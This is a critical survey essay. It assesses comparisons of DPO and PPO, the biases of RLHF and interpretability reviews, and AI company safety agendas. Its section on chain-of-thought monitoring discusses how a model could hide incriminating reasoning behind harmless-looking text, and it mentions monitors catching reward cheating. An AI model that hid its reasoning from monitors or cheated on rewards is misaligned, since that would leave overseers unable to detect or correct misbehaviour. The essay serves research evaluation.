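Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) began *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with a theoretical objection to DPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model never gives the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred the first answer to the second. The DPO loss depends only on those two answers and reaches its minimum once the model stops giving the second. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes this loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO cannot reach this outcome, because its KL penalty covers every answer the model might give. The team proved that any solution PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false.

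They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Much of the gap came from a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data. When the team first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset, DPO rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%, though the model was less helpful than when only pairs with two unsafe answers were removed. An iterative version of DPO, in which the model generates new answers and a reward model labels them, reached 99.9% but remained much less helpful than PPO.

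The largest gap was in programming. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and none after DPO. PPO had an advantage here that has little to do with human preferences, because the researchers could run test cases on each new program to decide its reward.

PPO also needed careful tuning. On APPS, another programming benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, and PPO with a small batch size reduced this to 18.0%. Larger batches, a normalized training signal and a slowly updated reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, so a team that had not tuned PPO would have concluded that DPO was better.

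Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that PPO surpasses other methods in all cases, but their tables contain exceptions. Iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO on SafeRLHF, and ordinary fine-tuning narrowly beat PPO on APPS with the 7-billion-parameter model. They have an interest in PPO too, because they released their own RLHF software, ReaLHF, with the paper.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison on more conventional tasks. Several of them had built Tülu 2, an open model trained with DPO. They took the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 from before its preference training, trained it with each method on the same five datasets, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on every dataset, but its lead averaged only 0.7 points.

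That average combines PPO's leads over DPO of 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning with a 2.5-point deficit in truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe. The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with good synthetic data and a large reward model, but acknowledged that DPO needs less computation and engineering.

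Their paper also contains a sentence that could mislead reviewers. It describes DPO as performing better than PPO in follow-up tests on Llama 3, but the accompanying table gives DPO 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a larger reward model. PPO scored lower than DPO only when the team changed the mix of training prompts.

The two studies undermine the broader claim that people drew from the original 61% to 57% result, but neither is strictly a failed replication. Both teams used newer and mostly larger models, and neither repeated the summarization experiment, so the original result still stands for its own setting.

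*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) looks for the causes of DPO's failures and includes a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and chooses the responses in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make the first response more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. When most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ and gives the best response a probability of only 0.21. The average reward falls to 0.895, compared with 1 for choosing at random. With equal numbers of comparisons, DPO ranks the best response first and the average reward is 1.17. The paper proposes a variant, AuxDPO, that keeps the right order in both cases, so its criticism of DPO also supports its own competing method. The test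 does not include PPO.

A fair summary of these studies is that well-tuned PPO has a small lead over DPO on general benchmarks and a large one on programming tasks with exact rewards, but requires more compute. DPO did better in the original tests on small models.

### How reviewers describe DPO

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) appeared two months after the DPO paper and before either unfavourable comparison. None of its 32 authors listed an affiliation with a company that builds AI models. They were critics of RLHF but hardly outsiders to the problem it addresses. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, had helped to develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another framework for learning what people want, which the review recommends as a way to analyse RLHF.

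They cite DPO among methods whose results are "competitive with RLHF", which was the assessment of DPO's own inventors. They also group it with methods that use feedback from a reward model, although its main attraction is that it doesn't need a separate reward model. A DPO specialist would have caught this small mistake.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come from preference-based reinforcement learning, a field that existed before it was applied to language models. They mainly cover methods with a separate reward model and explain its benefits, such as letting developers evaluate it on its own and use it to learn from unlabelled data. The survey spends about a page on how DPO and its relatives work and doesn't rank them against PPO. It spends about six pages on the theory of preference learning, in which several of its authors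 specialize. The survey first appeared in December 2023, before the unfavourable studies, and its authors later added papers from 2024.

Kaufmann and colleagues know the history better than DPO's inventors did. Two of them, Paul Weng and Eyke Hüllermeier, had co-written a 2014 paper on direct policy search from preferences. Rafailov and colleagues cite that paper among methods that generally estimate a reward first, in contrast to their own single-stage approach. Kaufmann and colleagues cite it as an early example of learning a policy directly, which matches its title. They had an interest in correcting this, as well as the knowledge to do so.

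Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines direct alignment algorithms as the methods "downstream of DPO" that train on preference data without a reward model. This definition suits a book for people who train language models, but it excludes the older methods. Lambert worked on Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two prominent models trained with DPO, and co-wrote the study by Ivison and colleagues, so he has a stake in both DPO's reputation and the result against it. His biography in the book lists many of the models and software libraries he has worked on, which helps readers judge his perspective.

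Reviews devoted to DPO start from its advantages. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call it a promising alternative that avoids reinforcement learning, though their abstract also mentions its "inherent limitations". A different survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), says DPO reduces complexity and makes training more stable. The claim about complexity is uncontroversial, but the one about stability needs qualifying because both DPO and PPO can fail badly. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, DPO training on CodeContest left the model writing meaningless code, and PPO training with small batches made the model worse than it was at the start.

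*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, cites both studies unfavourable to DPO. It correctly reports that Xu and colleagues found PPO superior with careful tuning. It then says Ivison and colleagues showed that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, but their results suggest the opposite. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset they tested, PPO led by 1.2 points, its joint largest margin. DPO came closest on HH-RLHF, an older and weaker dataset, where it trailed by 0.1 points.

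The same review later cites the study for a 2.5% gain from PPO over DPO, which contradicts its earlier account. That figure is the maximum gain, in mathematics, but the review presents it as the general difference.

Careless reading could explain this, but the error also helps the review's argument. A theorem in the review predicts that DPO will perform better when the data are diverse and PPO when exploration matters, and the review presents the two studies as agreeing with that prediction. Commitment to a theory can bias a summary as easily as commitment to a technique. The review's default recommendation is SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model and corrects for answer length. It recommends PPO only when the data cover too little, the model must explore beyond them, or the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost.

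Researchers can also leave out a study's unfavourable results when they cite it for something else. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, justifies its use of DPO by the method's popularity, simplicity and efficiency, and cites Ivison and colleagues in support. They did write that DPO is popular and efficient, but they recommended PPO, which the sentence citing them does not mention.

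| Review | Authors' stake or the review's focus | Account of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Critics of RLHF, some with their own reward-learning methods | Competitive with RLHF; written before the unfavourable studies |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023, later revised | Developers of earlier preference-learning methods | Described without a ranking against PPO |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | Review devoted to DPO | Promising, with inherent limitations |
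| *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025 | Review devoted to DPO | Simpler and more stable than RLHF |
| Lambert, 2025 | Worked on DPO-trained models and co-wrote an unfavourable study | One family within preference fine-tuning |
| *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026 | Review built around a unifying theory | Cites both unfavourable studies, one of them wrongly; recommends SimPO by default |

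### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues went further than the other reviewers in judging which of RLHF's weaknesses researchers could repair. They call a problem tractable if better methodology could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They label 13 problems tractable and 10 fundamental. The fundamental ones include four of the five problems with reward models, compared with four of the ten with human feedback. They describe the distinction as soft. For example, they count simple mistakes by human raters as tractable, even though nobody can eliminate them entirely.

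One of their fundamental problems is that every type of feedback trades detail against effort. Comparisons are easy to make but omit how strongly someone prefers an answer. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. The rater values B more highly on average, at 4 against 1, but will choose A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those choices will favour A.

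Some later experiments bear on these labels. The difficulty of optimizing a policy counts as tractable, which fits the finding that better settings raised PPO's score on APPS from 18.0% to 44.4%. Evaluating reward models also counts as tractable, but progress there was less impressive. Ivison and colleagues found that enlarging the training data for a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model they trained with it scored slightly lower, at 61.6 instead of 62.2.

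Most of the problems that Casper and colleagues labelled fundamental can still be called that, partly because the label is hard to refute. They allow that better methods can alleviate a fundamental problem, so only a complete solution within RLHF would refute the label, and none of the experiments described here comes close to one. In the programming experiments, the reward came from test cases instead of human raters, which fits their claim that people judge difficult work poorly and that the remedy lies outside RLHF.

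The label is less useful for comparing RLHF with rival methods. Casper and colleagues define RLHF as feedback, reward modelling and policy optimization combined, and DPO has no separate reward-modelling stage. But DPO learns from the same comparisons, so it would also favour type A in their example. Xu and colleagues showed that DPO can favour answers outside its training data, much as a reward model can overrate them. Several of the ten problems are therefore limits of learning from human judgements in general. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of RLHF's problems are broader challenges in machine learning, but a reader who sees only the labels could easily conclude that switching to DPO would avoid these problems.

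### Knowledge and allegiance

The factual errors in these reviews fit the knowledge hypothesis better than the allegiance hypothesis. Critics of RLHF misdescribed how DPO works, and DPO's inventors misclassified an older method, which that method's co-authors later described correctly. The error in the 2026 review is harder to assign to either hypothesis, because it favors the review's theory but contradicts a figure in the same review.

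Allegiance shows more clearly in what the reviews emphasise. Kaufmann and colleagues gave most space to the kind of method and theory they knew best, and the 2025 DPO survey repeats the inventors' claim about stability. The surveys' scope could also explain both choices, since a survey of DPO has to begin by explaining why anyone uses it. Leaving out unfavourable results would be stronger evidence of allegiance, but that is hard to test because Casper and colleagues' review and the first version of Kaufmann and colleagues' survey appeared too early to cite studies from 2024.

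The original comparisons give a clearer reason to care who did the work. DPO's inventors found DPO better, and a team with its own RLHF software found PPO better. Differences in tuning could explain this without any dishonesty. PPO's score on APPS more than doubled with tuning, and people who have built a PPO system are more likely to know which settings to change and to keep trying when the first run fails. DPO's inventors tuned PPO in their sentiment experiment but used someone else's model for dialogue. Ivison and colleagues had already built a successful model with DPO and still found PPO slightly better, which makes their result more credible than the larger leads for PPO that Xu and colleagues found.

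## Reviews written or led by AI companies

AI company employees can study models and training runs that outsiders never see, but their employer can stop them from publishing what they learn. A company's review of safety research may therefore be better informed than an independent one but less complete. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published such a review in 2025, and researchers from several competing companies signed a joint paper that July.

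### What the companies set out to write

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) appeared in April and has more than 100 pages before its references. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. All 30 authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and in the acknowledgements they thank only colleagues there for comments on the draft. The paper presents the research that its authors judge most important for a leading AI company to invest in. They write that they do not aim to cover the field exhaustively.

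Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on techniques that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They only briefly mention agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, as a worthwhile long-term bet. They leave out governance, although they consider it at least as important as the technical work. A university group that doesn't build products could have chosen very different topics. The Shah paper is better described as an agenda than a review, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field by outsiders, lists it as Google DeepMind's "public alignment agenda".

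Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, lists open problems for researchers who want their work to be useful to AI developers. The company's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe problems they thought important, sorted the answers into categories, and called the result a "tasting menu". Many entries are topics the team would like to see progress on but has no capacity to study, so the list doesn't show which research Anthropic itself has chosen to pursue.

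In the joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should use a second AI system to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers, and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. Their main reason is how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. While a transformer computes its next word, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to an early layer only through a word that the model writes and then reads. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the written text, which people can usually understand at present. The argument doesn't cover harmful acts that need little reasoning, and a model might still write harmless-looking text while the incriminating part of its reasoning stays hidden.

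Of the paper's 41 authors, 25 worked for companies that build AI models: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta, Amazon and Magic. The two first authors worked elsewhere, Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. The three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so whether this counts as a company-affiliated review depends on whether one goes by the first authors or the senior authors. The authors state that they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their institutions.

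### Their own work and their competitors' work

Korbak and colleagues cite 43 works, 26 of which were co-written by at least one of the paper's 41 authors. This share is high, but the authors include many of the people who had run the main experiments on chain of thought, and a paper that avoided citing them would have had little to discuss. Some of the self-citations are unflattering. The paper cites *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an Anthropic study that four of the authors had worked on, as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

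Korbak and colleagues respond to such results by changing the question. Earlier studies mostly tested faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. In their joint paper, they ask instead whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, which requires the text to contain enough of the incriminating reasoning but not a complete record. The distinction is sensible, and they list several ways in which monitoring could still fail. But people who want to keep using a technique are motivated to find distinctions like this one, which makes the existing negative results count for less. New tests of monitorability are needed to settle whether the change is justified, and Korbak and colleagues call for them.

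In Google DeepMind's April document, the clearest case of authors assessing their own method is in a section on limiting how hard an AI system optimizes. Shah and colleagues reject two older proposals because they reduce performance too much: an agent that takes the first action above some threshold of quality, and an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of actions. They are more positive about training the system only on short-term outcomes and having an overseer approve its plans. They call this approach a "notable exception" among the section's methods, most of which nobody has tested in frontier systems. They admit that a naive version could leave an agent unable to plan ahead, and that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer. Their judgement may well be right, but the experimental evidence they give for it comes from a study by the method's developers, and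 four of the seven people who wrote that study also wrote the April document.

Shah and colleagues treat another of their own papers, a critique of contrast-consistent search, quite differently. Contrast-consistent search, developed by researchers outside the company, is a method for finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to truth. Five of the document's authors had co-written the critique. The document cites it, then cites two studies that found better evidence for such directions, and calls the overall results mixed.

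Shah and colleagues directly compare their approach with those of other companies in three sentences of the introduction. They consider it most similar to Anthropic's, but with more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They agree with OpenAI that AI should eventually automate alignment research, but they see automation as a way to speed up the work, not as its main aim. Their sources for these positions are an Anthropic post from 2023 and an OpenAI post from 2022, which are both rather old for a field that changes this quickly.

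The rest of the document discusses competitors more. Three of its seven case studies of alignment stress tests, which are attempts to break the assumptions behind a safety plan, come from work by Anthropic researchers, in one case with partners. It also relies on an OpenAI study which found that a monitor catches more cheating when it reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Shah and colleagues are less enthusiastic about enumerative safety, a plan promoted by Anthropic researchers to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. They call it exciting if possible but "likely unachievable with current techniques", and support this with a study co-written by Neel Nanda, who is one of the group. Many independent researchers would agree with them. Still, accepting a competitor's evidence of danger, which is useful to every developer, is different from endorsing its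 research programme, which competes with one's own for staff and money.

Anthropic's list gives some outside work generous coverage. One section covers weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and explains OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2 supervising GPT-4. It presents both the hopeful outcome, in which the stronger model does better than its supervisor, and the bad one, in which it learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But for mechanistic interpretability, the list refers readers to the blog of Anthropic's own interpretability team, so a newcomer who follows it will start with one company's view of the field. Shah and colleagues also declined to survey that field, but they pointed to several reviews by outsiders, including Belinkov's review of probes.

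In the list, Anthropic is also cautious about probes. It calls monitoring a model's activations a less ambitious alternative to understanding its reasoning and sees a substantial risk that such monitors will fail when the data change. Two months later, Google DeepMind published nearly perfect results with probes, but they only partly answer this worry because they tested new kinds of user prompt. Anthropic was most concerned about the change from synthetic training examples to text that the model itself produces.

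### Sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's document

The April document came out days after Smith and colleagues posted their negative results on SAEs. Four of the post's eight authors also helped write the document, including Rohin Shah, the document's lead author. Lewis Smith, the post's first author, commented on the draft. The group was well placed to report these results, but the document's section on interpretability doesn't mention them or the similar study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which two of the document's authors had co-written.

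Shah and colleagues are cautious about SAEs in this section. They rate seven groups of techniques on several criteria, including how much confidence their conclusions deserve and how well they scale. They rate dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, as low in confidence and resource-intensive, and probing as low in confidence but light on resources. They acknowledge familiar faults in SAEs, such as imperfect reconstruction, and consider it vital to fix them, or at least limit their effect, before anyone draws high-confidence conclusions from SAEs. Elsewhere they write that interpretability has not yet enabled the safety applications they hope for.

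They leave out how the two methods compare. They write that probes sometimes generalize surprisingly well beyond their training data, and cite a 2023 paper by other researchers, although their own team had just measured this and found that probes did better than SAEs. They twice cite the unlearning paper by Farrell and colleagues as an example of controlling a model through SAE features, but don't mention that the approach compared unfavourably with fine-tuning, although Arthur Conmy co-wrote both texts.

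The documents also differ in tone. Shah and colleagues describe circuits built from SAE features as a "particularly exciting recent direction". One of the papers they cite is about transcoders, a relative of the SAE that imitates what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Smith and colleagues had listed transcoders among the techniques that were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon" and might never be. These opinions are compatible, since a research direction can be exciting without changing the field. But a funder who read only the April document would not learn that the company's interpretability team had decided to do less basic research on SAEs, which is a serious omission in a document about what a company should invest in.

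The most plausible explanation for the omission is that the authors were writing a short introduction to each technique and did not think of it as a place to rank them. The interpretability section may also have been finished months earlier, since a text with 30 authors and more than 100 pages is slow to change, but the authors were still adding material in March, and they cite at least three papers from that month. The post's informal format can't be the reason, because they cite other forum posts. They also seem unlikely to have been protecting SAEs, since some of them had just published a harsher verdict with the company's permission. The effect on readers is the same as if the authors had hidden the result, except that anyone who knows to look can easily find it.

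### What only developers can see

Only a developer can answer some of the questions that matter most for chain-of-thought monitoring. Korbak and colleagues list several ways training could make a model's reasoning harder to read. A developer might reward shorter reasoning, or show the reasoning to the people who rate the answers. It might train the final answers to score well with a model of human preferences, which could also change the reasoning behind them. Or it might greatly increase the amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these happened to a particular model.

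The 25 company authors presumably knew a good deal about these pressures, but the paper describes them only as possibilities. It does not state which companies apply them, to which models, or how much has already gone wrong.

The recommendations are similarly mild. Developers should build tests of monitorability, publish the results in new models' system cards, and consider the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. The paper sets no score below which a company should hold a model back, and it says a developer might reasonably accept slightly less monitorable reasoning in return for a large improvement in alignment. A firm threshold would have been premature, since the paper also says that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough. But employees of six competing companies would also have found it hard to agree on one, and a reader can't tell which reason was decisive.

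The paper makes no recommendation on whether companies should let users see a model's reasoning. It explains that users could report problems, but that the company would then be tempted to train the reasoning to look harmless, which could ruin it as evidence. The argument is good, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its models' reasoning private for commercial reasons, and the paper does not discuss that interest.

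Private data can also prevent others from checking a result that a company does publish. Smith and colleagues tested their probes on an openly available model, Gemma 2, but their out-of-distribution test included an internal chat dataset. Outsiders can therefore run a similar experiment but can't repeat the original exactly.

### Limits on publication

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists at the company, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth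 publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers today.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts that researchers told a newspaper DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than competitors' models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The accounts of this all go back to one newspaper report, so they do not confirm one another. If they are right, the missing evidence does not simply favour Google, because it includes results unfavourable to both companies. No reviewer can cite those results, even one inside the company who knows them.

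Google DeepMind published the negative SAE results only days before that report. The results were probably not very commercially sensitive, because the team had used a model anyone can download to test a technique used across the field. A finding that the company's flagship model is less safe than a competitor's would be more sensitive. This suggests that company reviews deserve more trust on how a technique works than on how well it works in the company's own products, or on whose products are safer. Companies sometimes publish evidence against techniques they favour, and competitors can test each other. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists published findings from a pilot alignment-evaluation exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI.

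Publication rules may also influence who stays to write the next review. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to the research group Zeki, Google DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter publication rules had made the company less attractive to people who care about research. The timing is consistent with this, but better offers from competitors could also explain the drop. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the figures.

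A quarter of those who had left in the previous year went to Anthropic. Vladimir Mikulik had also moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic by the time the April 2025 document appeared. He is one of its core contributors for work he did at Google DeepMind. Three months later he was a senior author of the chain-of-thought paper, with Anthropic as his affiliation. He presumably brought his expertise and any attachment to particular techniques to his new employer.

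## Critical reviews by skeptics and by authors of rival methods

Researchers who doubt interpretability have also reviewed it, and most of them work on something that competes with it for money or attention. The same test therefore applies to them as to practitioners, which is whether they report the results that count against their case.

### Tools that engineers can use

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, surveyed more than 300 works on the internal structure of neural networks and called the state of the research "largely unproductive". They mainly complain that researchers mistake hypotheses for conclusions. For example, a researcher looks at the images that activate a neuron and concludes that it detects dogs, without testing this. Räuker and colleagues want a prediction that could fail, such as that the model will get worse at recognizing dogs when the neuron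 is switched off. They also object to cherry-picking, and ask researchers to try their methods on parts of a network chosen at random or by an adversary. As a benchmark, they suggest planting a flaw in a model and measuring how well a tool helps people find it.

The survey cites studies for each of these faults but doesn't count how many methods pass or fail such tests. "Largely unproductive" is therefore a judgement about usefulness to engineers, and a reviewer who cared more about basic science could have read the same works more favourably. Near the end, Räuker and colleagues write that a number of techniques have proven useful for practical insights and debugging, which is hard to reconcile with their abstract.

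Stephen Casper, one of the survey's three lead authors, had a stake in its recommendations. The survey favours synthesizing adversarial examples, inputs built to make a model fail, to discover unknown faults. It repeatedly cites two such methods that Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another of its authors, had developed with colleagues. In February 2023 Casper began a series of forum posts with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), in which he argued that engineers working on real alignment problems rarely use interpretability tools. He also co-developed a benchmark for finding Trojans, hidden flaws planted in a network, and discussed it in an interview with Filan (2023). The field might well adopt this benchmark if it came to judge interpretability tools by their usefulness to engineers.

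Some defenders of interpretability reject the standard. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, researchers who study a model's internals need extra resources to do so but have to compete with methods that ignore the internals. The work that survives is then whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. Christopher Potts of Stanford University makes a milder point in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He accepts that caution about over-investing may be reasonable, but thinks a cautious person should still hope someone else takes the opposite view. Both replies work for research that aims only at understanding. They don't help a practitioner who recommends a tool for a job, because the person doing the job needs to know whether a method that uses fewer resources does it better.

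### Whether interpretability makes AI safer

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, examined the reasons given for expecting interpretability to reduce AI risk, starting from a list by Neel Nanda, nearly all of which he rejected. He disagreed, for example, that interpretability would let people audit models for deception or help them predict future systems. He thought researchers mostly used it to explain behaviour after the fact and that it had shown little predictive value. He added that successful interpretability could do harm by helping developers build more capable systems.

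Segerie's case is mostly conceptual. He found no convincing route from current research to safer AI. He warned readers that he had erred towards overstating his claims to prompt discussion of specific points.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this is the wrong way to reason about new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Segerie answered that Ngo's argument would protect any research programme from criticism. He has a point, because Ngo's analogy relies on a field that succeeded and doesn't show how often such bets fail. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, argues that because Segerie's thesis covers the vast majority of possible futures, an opponent needs only plausible assumptions under which interpretability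 helps.

In the comments on Segerie's post, a researcher Segerie had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability also objected that the post left out his view that the alternatives are even harder. Another commenter noted that Segerie mostly asserted the value of the alternatives he listed. Segerie conceded that he had not argued the positive case for governance and coordination, which he considered underfunded and more important than most alignment work. He had a stake in a rival use of money and held it to a lower standard than the research he criticized, much as a developer might with a new method.

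One commenter argued his case more strongly than he had, writing that explanations of a model's parts usually perform worse than a far smaller model would, even after heavy cherry-picking. The commenter estimated that a well-known study of neurons that detect curves in images explained about half of the loss but probably well under 10% of the information involved, because the last improvements in a model's performance are the hardest to get.

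### Neglected earlier work

Other critics accept the goal but say that newcomers to interpretability ignored their predecessors. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace how researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who had studied the internals of language models for years, came to work alongside a separate "mechanistic" community. They distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a claim about causes, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The two cultural senses refer to one movement of researchers and to the whole field of interpretability.

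*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts the dispute between the two communities. NLP researchers accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" methods that the older field had already adopted and refined. The newcomers answered that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. That may be true of the best work, but it doesn't excuse missing citations, which have practical consequences. For instance, someone who has never read Yonatan Belinkov on probes may not know that a high probe score needs to be checked against a control task.

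Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, so they have an interest in its claim to have come first. But publication dates make that claim easy to check, which leaves less room for bias than judging whether a method is promising. Their four definitions also help readers interpret other critics, because a failure in one part of interpretability can look like a failure of the whole field if the same word is used for both.

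### AxBench, a comparison by the inventors of a rival method

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs against about a dozen other methods, including a new one it introduced, on two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to distinguish passages that contain a concept from passages that don't. In steering, it has to make a model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

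They chose two layers in each of two Gemma models and drew 500 concepts for each layer from automatic labels of SAE features. Every concept came with 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that expressed the concept, and the Gemma model itself wrote the ordinary responses in the other half. The detection test included hard cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense. In the steering test, a judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

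$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. A method therefore can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" until the text falls apart.

The team's new method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction $w$ for each concept. It detects the concept in an activation $h$ by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot w)$, and steers by adding a multiple of $w$ to $h$. Difference in means is simpler. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and uses the result as the direction. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) takes differences between random pairs of activations and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters. Several AxBench authors had also invented LoReFT.

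| Method | Detection, mean AUROC | Steering, mean score from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

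Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs are not competitive at detection or steering. The table supports this conclusion for SAEs as people then used them, with automatic labels. But when the team used the training examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the failure at detection came from the labels, as the team acknowledged. Steering did not improve in the same way. The linear probe, which had outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful prompts in Google DeepMind's experiments, was worse than SAEs at steering, so "simple baselines" is too broad a term for the methods that outperformed SAEs.

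The treatment of ReFT-r1 shows a little favouritism. The abstract calls it competitive on both tasks, although on the larger Gemma model it scored about half as much as prompting. The text reports an 88.0% win rate against SAEs, but the table shows 81.8%. Wu and colleagues did publish the scores that let readers correct these descriptions, and their conclusion says that steering through activations is still far behind prompting. They also cited an earlier study in which SAEs did very well at stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code, and they thanked Nanda, an SAE developer, for advice on choosing features. As with the inventors of direct preference optimization, the main risk is that busy readers will repeat the summary without checking it against the numbers.

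### The complexity argument and representation engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can understand a large model from its parts. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. They reason that if a paragraph were enough to explain the model, developers could make the model far smaller. An explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

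This is a good argument against explaining an entire model. It applies less to explaining one behaviour, which might depend on a small part of the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesise the opposite, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Some behaviours probably have short, accurate explanations and others don't, and researchers can only find out which by experiment.

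As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott list techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset. Months of analysis of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model identified components that performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. They end the list with SAEs and DeepMind's recent negative results. They judge the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

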